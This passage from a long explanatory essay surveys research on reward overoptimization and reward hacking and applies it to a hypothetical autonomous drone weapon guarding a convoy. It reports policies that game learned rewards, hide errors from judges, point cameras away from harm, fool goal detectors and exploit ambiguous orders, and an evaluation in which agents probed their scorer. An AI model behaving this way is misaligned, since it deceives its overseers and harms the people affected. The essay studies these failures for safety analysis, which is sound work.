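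The same pattern appears in training without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too. They used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

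### Moving the peak, and stopping at it

Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so the true score took longer to decline. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help. These were 2022 models, and a newer one might need fewer comparisons, but a force with a few hundred comparisons of convoy nights is unlikely to make up the shortage by reusing them.

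Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the proxy reward model's score and the gold score was also about the same.

Gao and colleagues also tested the usual penalty on KL divergence and found that it had about the same effect as early stopping, or ending training sooner. Penalized runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence as unpenalized runs and settled partway along it. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the small model's score without measurably raising the gold score. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

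Early stopping works only if the trainer knows when to stop, which is impossible to tell from the learned reward because it keeps rising after performance on the intended goal has peaked. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate that peak in advance without a mathematical description of how the objective differs from what people intended. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization.

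That seems right for a trainer who can measure only the reward, but a trainer who can sample the true score during training can do better. Gao and colleagues could fit their curves to the early part of a run and extrapolate to the rest. A weapon developer could try something similar by asking the commander to score a sample of nights at several stages of training and stopping training when her scores level off. But she can score only what the cameras recorded, so her scores may still be rising after the true score has begun to fall.

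The other remedy is to collect fresh comparisons during training and refit the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues derived from their formula that if training is split into $k$ rounds, each covering a distance of $d/k$ with a refitted model, the final score is higher by $b\,d \log k$. In the invented example, covering the distance to the peak in four rounds would raise the score there from 1.8 to 4.3. They did not test this result, and it assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round. That assumption may not hold, because Wang and colleagues report that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

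### How much a set of judgements can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes one, which matters for any force with few commanders to provide comparisons.

Their theory treats the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the largest KL divergence the trainer allows, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Then the average improvement $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

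$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $M$ comes from a counting argument. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. Since the scores are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives only an average result. A policy can do no better than pick the top answer among those compared. The expected maximum of $2M$ normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $2M$, because each new record is harder to beat. The part with $K$ reflects a similar limit, since a policy held close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers even if the trainer knows which they are.

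If $p = 1$ and $K$ is large enough not to matter, the improvement is at most $3.9\sigma$ with 1,000 comparisons and at most $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000, so 300 times as many comparisons raise the limit by about a third.

If an officer needs ten minutes to compare two convoy nights, 1,000 comparisons would take about 170 hours, or roughly a month of work, and 300,000 would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years. A force that has only a month of an officer's time gives up less of the possible improvement than one might expect, but it has to stop training earlier. Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the limit $K$ with $\log(pM)$, since a smaller limit wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. With $p = 1$, the two terms in the bound are equal at a KL divergence of about 7.6 for 1,000 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. A force with a fast simulator and few officers can easily train past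 that point, since running the simulator overnight is much easier than finding another month of officers' time.

The ceilings also depend on $p$, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of how well judgements about one request carry over to another. If $p$ is 0.001, the ceilings fall to $1.5\sigma$ for 1,000 comparisons and $3.6\sigma$ for 300,000. A small force would therefore do better to ask about the kind of operation it expects than to spread its questions over every operation it might face.

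The gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the small models had 0.6 to 4 billion. The largest data set had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 requests. The researchers made data sets larger by adding requests, so the larger sets were also more varied. They tested each small model on 128 new requests, with 8,192 answers per request.

For the smallest model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score reached, against 57% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to choose between them, although the square root fit the larger models better when the labels were exact. Under either curve, each tenfold increase in comparisons raises the score by a modest amount. The trend persisted, with a looser fit, after random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

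The experiments had no human judges, and Aouad and colleagues trained no policies. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed language model had already written. The bound also assumes that scores are independent. Convoy nights resemble one another, so an officer's verdict on one is evidence about others that nobody compared. A good intent model could use that evidence to exceed the bound. Finally, $\Delta$ is an average, so a policy can improve the average night by $3\sigma$ and still produce an occasional night that the commander would consider a disaster.

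### When a limit on KL divergence fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL limit can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. The reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true score and $X$ is the error. $X$ has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$, so very large errors are rare but not vanishingly rare.

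A policy can exploit this by behaving normally on almost every night and occasionally producing a night that the model greatly overrates. Suppose that under the starting policy the probability of an error above $x$ is either $1/x^3$, which is a heavy tail, or $e^{-x}$, which is a light one. The goal is to raise the policy's average reward by at least 10 points.

| Overrating on the rare night | How often the policy produces it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
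|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1,000 | 1 night in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| at least 1,000,000 | 1 night in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, gaining the extra 10 points this way requires a divergence of about 10. The smallest divergence that gives the same gain is about 7.6, reached by making larger errors somewhat more likely across the board. With the heavy tail, the required divergence falls toward zero as the policy gains the points from rarer and larger errors. No KL limit above zero therefore prevents a policy from gaining the 10 points without improving the true score at all. In practice, training may never find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that the reward and the divergence would grow together.

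They also proved that if the errors have a light tail and are independent of the true score, and the true score has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the true score without bound. To see which case applied in practice, they tested two open reward models for language. Nearly all the tests suggested light tails, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only 0.02.

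Light tails alone can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on the true score. They give an example in which such dependence causes harm even though the model is right on average at every level of quality. Suppose an intent model makes large errors on middling nights and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest rewards then go to middling nights that the model overrated. The true score never gets more than one standard deviation above average, however strictly the trainer selects for reward.

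A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tail failure. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can itself distort an objective, for example by giving a trading program the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one. This seems manageable for the convoy, because only nights scored too high cause the problem. A developer could cap the top of the scale, since a night can hardly be better than everyone arriving unharmed, and leave the bottom open so that fifty injuries still score worse than five. The cap would not address dependent errors.

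### What a safe score for outcomes would require

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an objective consequentialist if it depends on the outcome and not on the actions that led there. An end-state reward that scores only how the night turned out is such an objective. They contrast this with an objective that evaluates actions directly, such as a reward for imitating a person. They claim that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed consequentialist objective tends to bring about a catastrophe, unless the people who specify the objective supply an impractical amount of information.

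By catastrophe they mean an average true score below a threshold $V^\dagger$. This threshold lies between the result of aimless behaviour, which they take to be useless but harmless, and the much worse result of expertly pursuing a goal unrelated to what anyone wants. Their theorem puts a minimum on $I$, the number of bits of information about the true score that the reward must contain to stay above the threshold:

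$$I \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true score when a capable system pursues an unrelated goal. The factor $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If each outcome is rarely attainable, the reward has to rank many fallback outcomes correctly.

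If $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable more than one time in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two nights yields at most one bit, so the officers would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons.

This large number comes from the assumption that the true score of one outcome reveals nothing about the score of any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a score. They argue that the requirement stays large because a group may be as hard to attain as any single member. That follows if all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments, but it fits the convoy poorly. "Convoy through, nobody harmed" covers countless different outcomes, and competent drones might achieve one of them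 half the time. With $p_{\text{att}}$ at one half, the minimum falls to five comparisons, and the theorem no longer rules out anything a trainer would try. The argument therefore depends on how far judgements generalize, which is an input to the theorem.

Even so, their objection to fixing flaws as they appear applies to weapons. Designers can usually patch a reward against a failure they have identified, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

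Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information a reward can contain, however small, some reward within that limit beats aimless behaviour when optimized with some positive amount of pressure, provided that some of the equally promising starting policies are in fact better than others. This supports KL limits and early stopping in principle, but it doesn't establish how much pressure is right.

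The premise that aimless behaviour is harmless needs checking for an armed drone. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an untrained robot that falls over. An untrained drone would probably crash, but it might still fire its weapon, since firing takes much less skill than flying. A KL limit keeps the policy near its starting point, so it protects the town only if the starting policy was safe there. The theorem also concerns a system that pursues its objective with full knowledge of its environment. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it covers a policy that developers stop training early and then deploy without further learning, which is probably how they would field a weapon.

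### Hand-written rewards under the same pressure

These results do not suggest that hand-written rewards are safer. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks. They trained policies on each reward and scored those policies with a separate formula for what they wanted.

| Task | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Fell suddenly as the policy grew |
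|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling cars on a highway | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting rules in an epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flying a plane in the game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dosing insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one highway task, the goal was to shorten the average commute, but policies were rewarded for high average speed. Small policies learned to merge their cars smoothly into the traffic, and nothing in their behaviour suggested that larger policies would instead stop their cars on the ramp. Stopping there meant that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down, which raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

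Pan and colleagues also tested forms of capability other than model size. When the highway policy could control its cars more finely, the reward it was trained on stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. More infection testing, which gave the epidemic policy better information, tended to lower the true reward slightly. The same could happen when a weapon developer fits a better camera or a more precise flight controller and retrains on an unchanged reward, so test results from before the upgrade would no longer be reliable.

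Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies, is the closest of the four to a weapon. One flawed reward rewarded the policy for surviving and penalized it for shooting, while the true reward was the game's ordinary score. More capable policies did better on both because they flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. Some policies, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing. Under the other flawed reward, which penalized jerky flying too little, the true reward rose early in training and then fell, much like the gold score in the language experiments.

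These results seem to conflict with the finding that larger language models did not overoptimize more, but several differences between the experiments could explain this. Gao and colleagues started from language models that could already answer requests and compared them at equal KL divergence. Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand and did not hold divergence equal. It would be rash to conclude that a learned reward protects against overoptimization by a more capable policy.

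The two kinds of reward do differ in how people can repair them. An engineer who sees a car parked on the ramp can replace the speed term in the formula with commute time. A learned reward has no such term, so its trainers have to collect comparisons in which the bad behaviour loses, refit the model, and check that the correction hasn't introduced errors elsewhere.

### From written answers to a contested road

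The numbers from the language experiments don't apply to a weapon. A KL divergence of 10 is a large change for a policy that writes one answer, but divergence adds up over a sequence of actions. A drone that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so an average divergence of 0.001 per decision adds up to 36. Even within one experiment, reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. A developer would have to measure the curve for the weapon, using a trusted stand-in for the commander.

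Text is also more predictable than a road at night. When a language model adds a word, the result is exactly the old text plus that word. Kwa and colleagues rely on this certainty when they extend their heavy-tail theorem from outcomes to policies. A drone's action can have different results depending on the weather and what other people do, so a policy may be unable to reliably produce a night that the learned reward badly overrates. This might make some errors harder to exploit than in text.

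An opponent makes the problem worse, and the language experiments did not include one. Their test requests came from the same sources as their training requests, and nobody chose them to make the policy fail. Attackers who notice that the drones never fire near the town will start to come through it. A policy trained on the firing model, which penalizes every shot near the town, would let them through. The true score would then fall even though the policy had not changed. A KL divergence measured in the simulator would not reveal this drop, because it averages over the situations that arose there.

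An opponent can learn to beat the drones by trial and error, without knowing anything about the reward. Maier and colleagues describe a related problem, performativity, in which a system in use changes the environment it learned from, as when a recommendation system alters its users' habits. Trainers can add simulated attackers that learn to beat the policy, but this prepares the policy only for the tactics those attackers discover.

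In 2022, Gao and colleagues also excluded deliberate manipulation of the reward because their models weren't capable of it, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. Wang and colleagues describe models that exploit the biases of the judge scoring them, and others that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. A drone's policy could do comparable damage without such sophistication if a slight turn early in the flight points the cameras away from the town. The turn would add little KL divergence between actions, which is one reason some researchers prefer to limit the states a policy visits.

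## Robots that satisfy a learned goal detector without reaching the goal

A drone that turns its cameras away from the town gains reward because of what its judges can't see. Robots have done much the same in experiments where the reward comes from a goal detector, software that estimates from camera images whether a robot has finished its task. A goal detector is probably the closest published analogue to an end-state reward, because it scores outcomes and people teach it with examples instead of writing a formula.

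### Teaching a detector with pictures of success

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic version of the method. A user supplies pictures of the finished task, such as a mug standing on a coaster. The robot then moves at random while its camera collects pictures of the unfinished task. A classifier learns to tell the two sets apart and outputs a probability $p$ that the task is finished in any new picture. The usual reward is $\log p$, so the reward is −4.6 when $p$ is 1% and −0.1 when $p$ is 90%.

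With a learned goal detector, the user doesn't need a reward formula or any idea of how to do the task. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows why this appeals to engineers. The researchers wanted a robot arm to drape a cloth over a box, and first tried a hand-written reward for bringing the gripper close to its final position. The gripper moved straight to that position without draping the cloth. A detector can also accept several kinds of success. When the task was to put a book on a shelf with more than one empty slot, the policy usually chose the nearest slot. Many different nights could likewise satisfy the convoy commander.

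Trainers still have to decide when the goal must hold. Fu and colleagues distinguish between wanting an event at every moment, at one set moment, or at least once. In a simulated running task, the robot's average distance from its target was about 1.3 units under both "every moment" and "at least once". At its closest, it came within 1.0 units under "at least once" but only within 2.0 under "every moment". The goal "road open" could mean any of the three. A policy trained on "at least once" could open the road at midnight and close it again before the convoy arrived.

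### Fooling the detector, and a partial repair

The classifier has learned only to separate pictures of success from pictures of random movement, so its ratings can be badly wrong when training leads the policy to states unlike either. In one of Fu and colleagues' simulations, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away. With the plain classifier as its reward, the robot finished an average of 2.7 metres from the spot under "every moment". Under "at least once", it finished an average of 3.9 metres away, farther than where it started.

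The fix is to keep refitting the classifier during training, adding the policy's own recent states as negative examples. If the classifier wrongly scores one of the policy's images as the goal, that image is soon labelled a failure and stops earning reward. With this change, the crawling robot finished about 0.6 metres from the target, compared with 1.0 to 1.6 metres when trained with an exact reward for standing in the goal area. The learned reward probably worked better because it rose gradually as the robot approached, while the exact reward gave nothing until the robot arrived.

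Nobody checks these automatic labels, so the method also labels pictures of real successes as failures. This does little damage if those pictures resemble the user's examples, which are labeled as successes, because the classifier then gives both about a 50% probability of success and everything else a lower one. But if a real success looks different from the examples, the classifier learns to reject it. Fu and colleagues reduced this risk by supplying between 500 and 10,000 examples of success per task.

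Singh and colleagues had only 80 examples per task, so they also had the robot show the user one picture at regular intervals and ask whether the task was finished. They compared the methods over ten trials each on a real robot arm.

| Task | Plain classifier | Own states as negatives | Human answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
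| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

A perfect record over ten trials is still compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, but the combination clearly beat the plain classifier, and it needed only 25 to 75 answers per task. The answers helped most when Singh and colleagues asked about the picture that the classifier rated most likely to show success. Asking about the pictures it was least sure of worked poorly, because a policy exploits the pictures that the classifier overrates. A force with few officers could likewise have them review the nights that the intent model scores highest.

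### Failures that look like success

The repair can't help when a failure and a success produce the same picture. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, which fooled the human judges giving the feedback. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, which was sensible but depended on somebody noticing the trick. Over the convoy road, a second camera angle might serve the same purpose if the developers knew which view was misleading.

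A detector can also fail in states that the policy has not visited and the judges have not seen. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) used a simple navigation task in which a point moves across a square to a goal region in the lower left and must avoid a trap in the upper right. During training the point always started in the lower-left corner, so it seldom went near the trap. Reward models fitted to its ordinary behaviour extrapolated wrongly, assigning high reward to continuing up and to the right, past the goal. When the researchers started the point in the opposite corner, it never reached the goal and fell into the trap 75% of the time.

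An intent model could make the same mistake about the convoy. Suppose officers compared different nights and preferred those on which the drones pushed attackers back from the road. The model might extrapolate that pushing them back farther is always better, and so reward pursuing them into the hills after the convoy has passed. Aborting that pursuit would then lower the reward, even though the commander already had everything she asked for.

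Reddy and colleagues addressed this problem by inventing situations and asking users about them. Their software generated four kinds of hypothetical behaviour: behaviour with the highest predicted reward, behaviour with the lowest, behaviour on which several reward models disagreed, and behaviour unlike anything already labelled. The resulting model recognised every unsafe state, and the policy never entered the trap. The users in this experiment were simulated and always gave the right answer. Officers may find an invented situation hard to judge if it is too strange, and in a car-racing game the method worked best when the researchers kept the invented situations realistic.

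### Vision-language models as judges

Many robot researchers now use a pretrained vision-language model to score a video against a written instruction. This resembles an intent model that works directly from the commander's sentence. Using a pretrained model avoids the need to collect examples, but policies exploit these models too.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a learned reward model's scores had to assemble a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies trained with GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro as judges also quickly found behaviour that scored well without succeeding. Across 40 tasks, robots starting from random behaviour learned fewer than ten with those models or other existing ones. They learned 24 with the researchers' own model, which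 had trained on deliberately flawed attempts as well as good ones. The researchers ran this comparison themselves.

Some of the errors are easy to reduce. *VLAW* (2026) found that asking a model for a yes-or-no verdict produced too many false successes. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80% substantially reduced false successes on 40 hand-labelled attempts. A threshold like this still misses errors the model makes with high confidence. Rewording the instruction can also change the score, and *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) documents reward models that score the same robot run differently after a paraphrase.

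These robots find a goal detector's errors by accident, through trial and error. More capable systems may search for such errors deliberately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### More successes and more wrong targets

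*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on exploitation. The researchers trained policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a published vision-language reward model. A simulator recorded which drawer the robot opened. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and a wrong one in 14.1%.

| Reward | Change in right drawer | Change in wrong drawer |
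|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The change of +1.6 is within the margin of error, so only the learned rewards clearly led policies to open the wrong drawer more often. The problem also appeared on a physical robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

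The success rate alone would have made this training look good, and so would a standard accuracy check. Given one random success and one random failure from the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely above chance. The overall figure was still high because other failures were easy to recognise and about five times as common as wrong drawers.

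Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the probability of an outcome $x$ becomes

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the outcome's reward. An outcome becomes more common if it scores better than the outcomes it can replace. A wrong drawer scores far better than a robot arm waving in the air, so training turns some of the waving into wrong drawers, even if right drawers score higher still.

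Some invented numbers show what this could mean for the convoy. Before training, 20% of nights go well, 15% involve harm in the town that no camera records, and the convoy fails to get through on the other 65%. The intent model scores a good night at 0.8 and a failed one at 0.2. The table gives the shares of good nights and of nights with unseen harm after training, for two scores the model might give to unseen harm.

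| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Unseen harm scores 0.7: good / harm | Unseen harm scores 0.9: good / harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% / 15% | 20% / 15% |
| 0.5 | 39% / 24% | 35% / 32% |
| 0.1 | 78% / 21% | 33% / 67% |
| 0.05 | 91% / 9% | 15% / 85% |

Mild training makes both good nights and harmful nights more common, whether unseen harm scores slightly below or slightly above a good night. If it scores below, stronger training eventually makes harmful nights rarer. If it scores above, the share of good nights rises and then falls, like the true score in the language-model experiments. A developer who looked only at the good nights at $\beta = 0.5$ could not easily tell which case applied.

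The calculation assumes that the policy can exchange any outcome for any other. When it can't, only the outcomes that compete with each other matter. In a second task, a robot had to stack a red cube with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed with stacking the right one. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements Robometer would get wrong. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. A weapon developer could run the same check on a starting policy before training it further.

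Their repair removes credit for moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. The software redraws each video with those objects back in their original positions, and Robometer scores the redrawn version. The figure for right drawers then rose by 14.1 points and the figure for wrong drawers by 1.9. This method works for a cabinet, where the other drawers are irrelevant to the task, but less well for a commander's intent, which leaves out many things that matter. For example, erasing a burning farmhouse from the recording would make the score less accurate.

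The wrong-object problem carries over fairly directly to weapons. Destroying the wrong vehicle looks much more like success than missing everything. If an intent model scores it that way, training can increase both correct and wrong hits. Officers could guard against this by comparing correct strikes with convincing mistakes, instead of spending most of their time on obvious failures.

### Judging from partial evidence

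In the drawer experiment, the camera images showed which drawer was open, but the model misjudged them. In the convoy case, an injury may appear in neither the sensor feeds nor the damage reports that the intent model receives, so the model would have no evidence of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training on the judgements of people who see only part of what happened. It assumes that judges fill the gaps with beliefs about what probably happened and then score the result honestly. Training therefore favours whatever looks best given those beliefs.

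Lang and colleagues identify two ways this goes wrong. In deceptive inflation, the policy earns a higher score by making judges overestimate the outcome more than they otherwise would. In overjustification, the policy corrects the judges' underestimate but makes the outcome worse in doing so. Neither requires the policy to intend anything. They prove that if what the judges see is a fixed function of what happened, a policy that earns the highest possible score without achieving the best possible outcome must do at least one of these things, compared with a policy that achieves the best outcome but not the highest score.

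In one example, a software assistant installs programs and can hide error messages from the log. If users assume that a silent log means nothing went wrong, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. If they distrust silent logs too much, training teaches it to fill the log with detail they don't want to read.

For the convoy, suppose the true score is 2 points if it gets through, minus 3 if anyone in the town is harmed. One policy keeps the town in view, and harm occurs on 20% of nights. Its true average is 1.4, and the officers give it the same average because they can see any harm. Another policy keeps its cameras away from the town and takes less care, so harm occurs on 30% of nights and its true average is 1.1. But if the officers assume a 10% chance of harm when they have no footage, they will score it at 1.7. Training favours this second policy whenever the officers assume a chance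 below 20%.

More suspicious officers create the opposite problem. Suppose that guarding the road properly leaves no drone free to film the town. The convoy always gets through, harm occurs on 20% of nights, and the true average is again 1.4. Officers who assume a 40% chance of harm will score this at 0.8. A policy could instead take a drone off the road to film every street, but the convoy would then get through on only 80% of nights. If harm stays at 20%, this policy's true average is 1.0, and the officers, who now see everything, will also score it at 1.0. Training will favour filming, although the commander would rather have the drone on the road.

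Correct beliefs would solve both problems, but the officers would need to know how often each policy causes harm they can't see, and the policy keeps changing during training. Lang and colleagues also consider telling the learning software what the judges could see, so that it can correct for their beliefs. This produced the best policy in three of four small test cases, and the ordinary method produced it in none. In the fourth case, the feedback fitted more than one set of preferences, so even a perfect model of the judges would not show which set was right. The correction also requires a description of what each judge believes, which nobody has for a group of officers.

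A simulator allows a more direct remedy because it records everyone it counts as injured. Developers can show that record to the officers and give it to the intent model. The drawer results suggest this would help a great deal, since training on the simulator's own record avoided most of the harm. The record would not cover injuries the simulator doesn't represent, such as a patient who can't reach a hospital because the road is closed. It would also be unavailable if the developers later retrained the policy on real operations. For those, Lang and colleagues mention combining many easily obtained judgements from partial evidence with a few from full evidence, which are harder to get. Here, that would mean sending someone into the town after some of the nights.

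The analysis leaves out systems that report outcomes to the judges. If the drones' software writes the damage reports, training could affect the content of those reports too, and the reports might also change the commander's next order.

### Limiting where a policy goes

A developer who can't perfect the reward can still limit how far the policy strays from familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that the usual limit, on the KL divergence between actions, restricts the wrong thing.

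Under one definition, a reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a starting policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the starting policy did. An earlier definition called a proxy unhackable only if it was a rescaled copy of the true reward, which almost no practical reward would satisfy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later used the newer definition in a proof and described it as less strict.

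By this definition, whether the drawer robot was hacking its reward depends on the penalty for a wrong drawer. If a right drawer scores 1 and most failures score 0, the 10.2-point gain in successes outweighs the 10.9-point rise in wrong drawers only if that penalty is less than about 0.94. A penalty that small is plausible for a household robot. For a weapon, hitting the wrong target is usually far worse than missing, so the same training would count as reward hacking even though the success rate rose.

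A limit on the average change per decision can miss a change that greatly alters which states a policy visits. Suppose each drone chooses a direction once, early in the night. The starting policy turns the camera away from the town one time in a hundred, while the trained policy always does, and the two otherwise behave the same. That choice has a KL divergence of 4.6, but averaged over the 36,000 decisions in an hour's flight, it comes to about 0.0001 per decision, so a limit on the average would barely affect it. Yet the drones now spend almost all their time in a situation that the starting policy was in only 1% of the time, which a limit on the states visited would detect immediately.

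Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference in visited states, or in states and actions together, with the $\chi^2$ divergence, which penalizes rare situations much more heavily than KL does. For the camera turn it is about 99. They prove that if the proxy's correlation with the true reward is $r$, then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

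where both $\Delta$s are improvements over the starting policy, in standard deviations. With $r = 0.8$ and a divergence of 1, a gain of one standard deviation on the proxy guarantees half a standard deviation of true improvement. With the camera turn's divergence of 99, the proxy would have to rise by about six standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement at all. They also prove that almost no limit on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

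They tested both kinds of limit in five settings. Three came from Pan and colleagues: highway traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. Its flawed reward also gives the robot points for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table shows the true reward in these four settings, using the better of the KL and $\chi^2$ versions of each limit.

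| Task | Starting policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on states | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a limit, every policy ended up worse than it started. Limiting actions prevented this but brought essentially no improvement in the epidemic and insulin tasks. In the insulin task, the flawed reward counted the cost of the drug, so under this limit the policy gave slightly less insulin at each step. Each dose looked ordinary, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Limiting the states kept blood sugar near where the starting policy had kept it. In the fifth setting, a language model wrote single answers.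 The two kinds of limit are equivalent there, which may be why limiting actions has worked reasonably well for chatbots.

A weapon acts over thousands of steps, so it is closer to the insulin pump than to the chatbot. But the table somewhat overstates how well both methods would work, because Laidlaw and colleagues reported each limit at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a weapon developer can't measure. The theorem suggests a strength, but that strength depends on $r$, and officers who see only the drones' recordings can't measure how well the intent model correlates with harm the recordings don't show. The method also estimates the divergence with another learned classifier that distinguishes the trained policy's states from the starting policy's, and that classifier can make mistakes too.

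The guarantee also requires that the trained policy enter only states that the starting policy could have reached. A developer can ensure this for an insulin pump in a simulator. On the convoy road, the attackers partly determine which states the drones enter, and a new tactic can put the drones in states that no starting policy has reached.

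## Language models that choose the convenient reading of an order

Keeping a policy close to familiar behaviour does not help if an order can be read in two ways and both lead to familiar behaviour. For example, "road open" could mean open at 0600 or open all day. A language model can work out both meanings from the words, and some models then choose the one that suits another goal.

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested this by prompting a model with a goal and an instruction to comply with the user. The user then made an ambiguous request. Its obvious meaning conflicted with the goal, but a less obvious one did not.

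### One object when the user wants several

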